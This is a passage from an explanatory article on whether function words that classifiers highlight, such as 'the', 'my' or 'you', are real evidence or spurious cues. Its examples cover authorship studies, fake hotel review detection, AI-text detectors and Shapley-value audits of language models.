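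In one experiment the survey reports, eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics in three genres. A classifier identified which of two students had written a text 81.5 percent of the time using 60 function words, and 88.1 percent of the time using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks. The conditions were favourable because topics and genres matched across students, so differences in them could not help or mislead the classifier.

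One experiment used texts by nine Chinese authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers that used function words and characters worked well when the training and test texts were in the same form, but did little better than chance when trained on the classical texts and tested on the vernacular ones. In a study of eight novelists, classifiers that used only function words were about as accurate as those that used only content words.

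A Greek study in the survey is directly relevant to the highlighted "the" in a topic classifier. Mikros and Argiri examined newspaper articles by two authors on culture and politics, and found that the frequencies of four of ten common function words differed significantly by topic. A larger set of stylistic measures was enough to recognise the topic 79.5 percent of the time. With only the 22 measures least affected by topic, topic recognition fell to chance, while author recognition fell only from 96 to 93 percent.

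Function words are thus better evidence of topic than people usually assume, and an SVM that gives "of" a weight for sci.space may have learned a real difference between topics. But this study had only two authors and two topics, so it doesn't show that the same words would separate twenty newsgroups or that the differences would hold for other writers.

### Fake hotel reviews

Function words are also useful for recognising fake reviews, though the reasons are less clear. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. They paid 400 workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to write a fake five-star review of one of the same hotels. They tested their SVMs only on hotels that weren't in the training data. The best SVM, which used words, word pairs and counts of words in psychological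 categories, was 89.8 percent accurate. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews got between 53 and 62 percent right.

The SVM's strongest signs of a fake review include "my", "I" and "my husband", as well as "Chicago" and "luxury". Signs of a genuine one include "on", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". Ott and colleagues link these words to research suggesting that liars struggle to invent spatial details. That makes "on" reasonable evidence, because someone who stayed at a hotel can describe what was on which floor. Even an SVM that received only the share of each part of speech was 73 percent accurate, and its largest weight was on possessive pronouns.

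In earlier psychological studies, people who lied about their views on personal issues used "I" and "my" less. Researchers attributed this to the liars' wish to distance themselves from the lie. Ott and colleagues speculate that their fake reviewers used these words more because they wanted to sound as if they had been there. A classifier that relied mainly on these words could therefore do worse than guessing if it was trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other.

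The pattern might also depend on who wrote the reviews. Ott and colleagues removed reviews by first-time TripAdvisor members from the genuine set to reduce the risk of fakes. The SVM therefore learned to distinguish experienced reviewers from paid workers who were probably new to the site, and "my" could be partly a sign of inexperience. Testing on unseen hotels doesn't rule this out, because the two groups of writers differ in the same way for every hotel. Testing on genuine reviews by first-time members would be better, if researchers could be sure the reviews were genuine.

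Lai and colleagues expected pronouns to be important for all their models on a version of this data with 1,200 reviews, but found that they weren't always. The models' accuracy ranged from 83.4 percent for XGBoost to 90.9 percent for BERT. The LSTM, which was 88.4 percent accurate, put its attention mainly on nouns. A classifier may therefore be able to recognise fake reviews without pronouns, though, as with the articles planted in beer reviews, attention on "husband" doesn't rule out that the model used the "my" before it.

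### When a highlighted function word is a fault

Whether a highlighted function word indicates a fault in the classifier thus depends on the task and on whether the word's link with the category holds in new data. For example, "Re" is a spurious cue in Ribeiro's religion data, because people of any belief reply to messages. In Rönnqvist's web pages, it was selected in all 100 runs as a sign of a discussion. It probably comes from reply titles there too, but a page full of replies is a discussion, so the word is strong evidence.

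New data has to differ from the training data in the clues that a classifier might wrongly rely on. A random selection of newsgroup posts keeps the same authors and software in both the training and test sets, so "Posting" predicts the newsgroup equally well in both. Ott and colleagues kept whole hotels out of training, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising facts about a particular hotel. The equivalent for newsgroups would be to test on authors whose posts were all kept out of training. Accuracy would then fall if the classifier had relied on names and personal habits.

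Word counts can give an earlier warning. Suppose "of" makes up 3.6 percent of the words in sci.space and 3.0 percent in the other groups. An auditor could leave out the five most prolific contributors and count again. If the sci.space figure drops to 3.0 percent, those five people caused the difference, and it is useless elsewhere. If the figure stays at 3.6 percent, the pattern is more widespread, and the next step would be to look for it in posts about space from another website or decade.

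Wang recommends similar comparisons for authorship, such as following the same authors across genres or comparing different authors within one conversation. In an experiment with Reddit comments, the second comparison showed that most of a model's apparent skill at recognising style had come from differences in subject. The model had to tell whether two comments had the same author. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on Reddit, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation.

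### Classifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

Such audits are harder for detectors of machine-written text, because the chatbots keep changing. A detector may correctly highlight a function word that one chatbot overuses, but the next version may not overuse it. In an experiment with French literature described in the survey, a linear classifier assigned 96.6 percent of genuine passages to the right author, but only 66.4 percent of language models' imitations to the imitated author. It attributed 84.4 percent of one company's imitations of Proust to him, but 49.0 percent of another's. An audit that uses text from only one chatbot can't show whether a highlighted word will help detect text from others.

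Many people also use language models to correct their own writing, which produces texts between the human and generated classes. According to research in the survey, AI editing and AI writing have opposite effects on how predictable the wording is. A detector trained on fully human and fully generated texts may therefore respond unexpectedly to a corrected essay, and its highlights on such essays would need a separate check.

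Rewriting texts can also help audit a classifier, because it changes the wording while roughly preserving the content. Malik and Awan (2026), whose results Wang discusses, had a language model rewrite texts heavily and then tested whether an authorship classifier could still identify the writers. Its accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but didn't fall at all on news articles by Reuters journalists. Each journalist covers a fixed subject, so the classifier could apparently identify them by subject alone. If a heatmap of these articles had highlighted mainly function words, this result would be a reason to doubt the heatmap, or at least to doubt that the classifier needed those words.

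A model that moderates online comments might highlight "you" in an insult. This could be good evidence, because insults usually address someone, but people also write "you" when they thank or advise each other. An auditor could count how often "you" occurs in harmless comments, then replace it with a name in a sample of comments and see how many decisions change. If the model flags a large share of friendly comments that contain "you", and stops flagging them after the replacement, it is relying on the word too much.

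Language models can classify texts on instruction, but *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out that a language model is itself a classifier, whose categories are all the tokens that could come next. GPT-5 has about 200,000 of these. In the post's example, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" consists of eight tokens, and the most likely next token is "No", with a probability of about 36 percent. Computing exact Shapley values for that probability would take only 2⁸ = 256 runs of the model, one for each subset of the question's tokens.

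Researchers have used Shapley values in this way to study how language models choose between products and whether they show human-like cognitive biases. They found that tokens with hardly any information had a disproportionate influence on the models' decisions, an effect called token noise. This resembles the highlighted "the" in the newsgroup SVM, but it seems harder to excuse, because a model is a poor substitute for a human consumer if its choice between two products changes with a word irrelevant to both, whatever caused the change.

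An auditor can't confirm this kind of influence the way Ribeiro and colleagues did, because they had the labelled posts and could count "Posting" in them. A language model that classifies on instruction may never have had a labelled training set for the task, and outsiders usually can't search the text it learned from, so they have to change the prompt and observe the decisions.

Random variation complicates such tests. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that the guarantees of Shapley values may fail because a language model's output can vary for the same input. Suppose a model puts a post in sci.space 80 percent of the time and in sci.med 20 percent of the time, and the word "the" has no influence. If the model is run once with the word and once without it, the two answers will still differ with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so about a third of such tests would wrongly suggest that the word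 affects the classification.

If the software gives the probabilities of its answers, the auditor can compare them directly. Otherwise, the auditor needs to run both versions many times. With 100 runs of each, chance alone would rarely shift the share of sci.space answers by more than about 11 percentage points, so a larger shift would be good evidence that the model reacts to the word. The auditor should also repeat the test on many posts and with several harmless changes of wording. If every small change shifts the answers by a similar amount, the model is sensitive to wording in general, and a highlight on "the" doesn't show that this word has a special effect.
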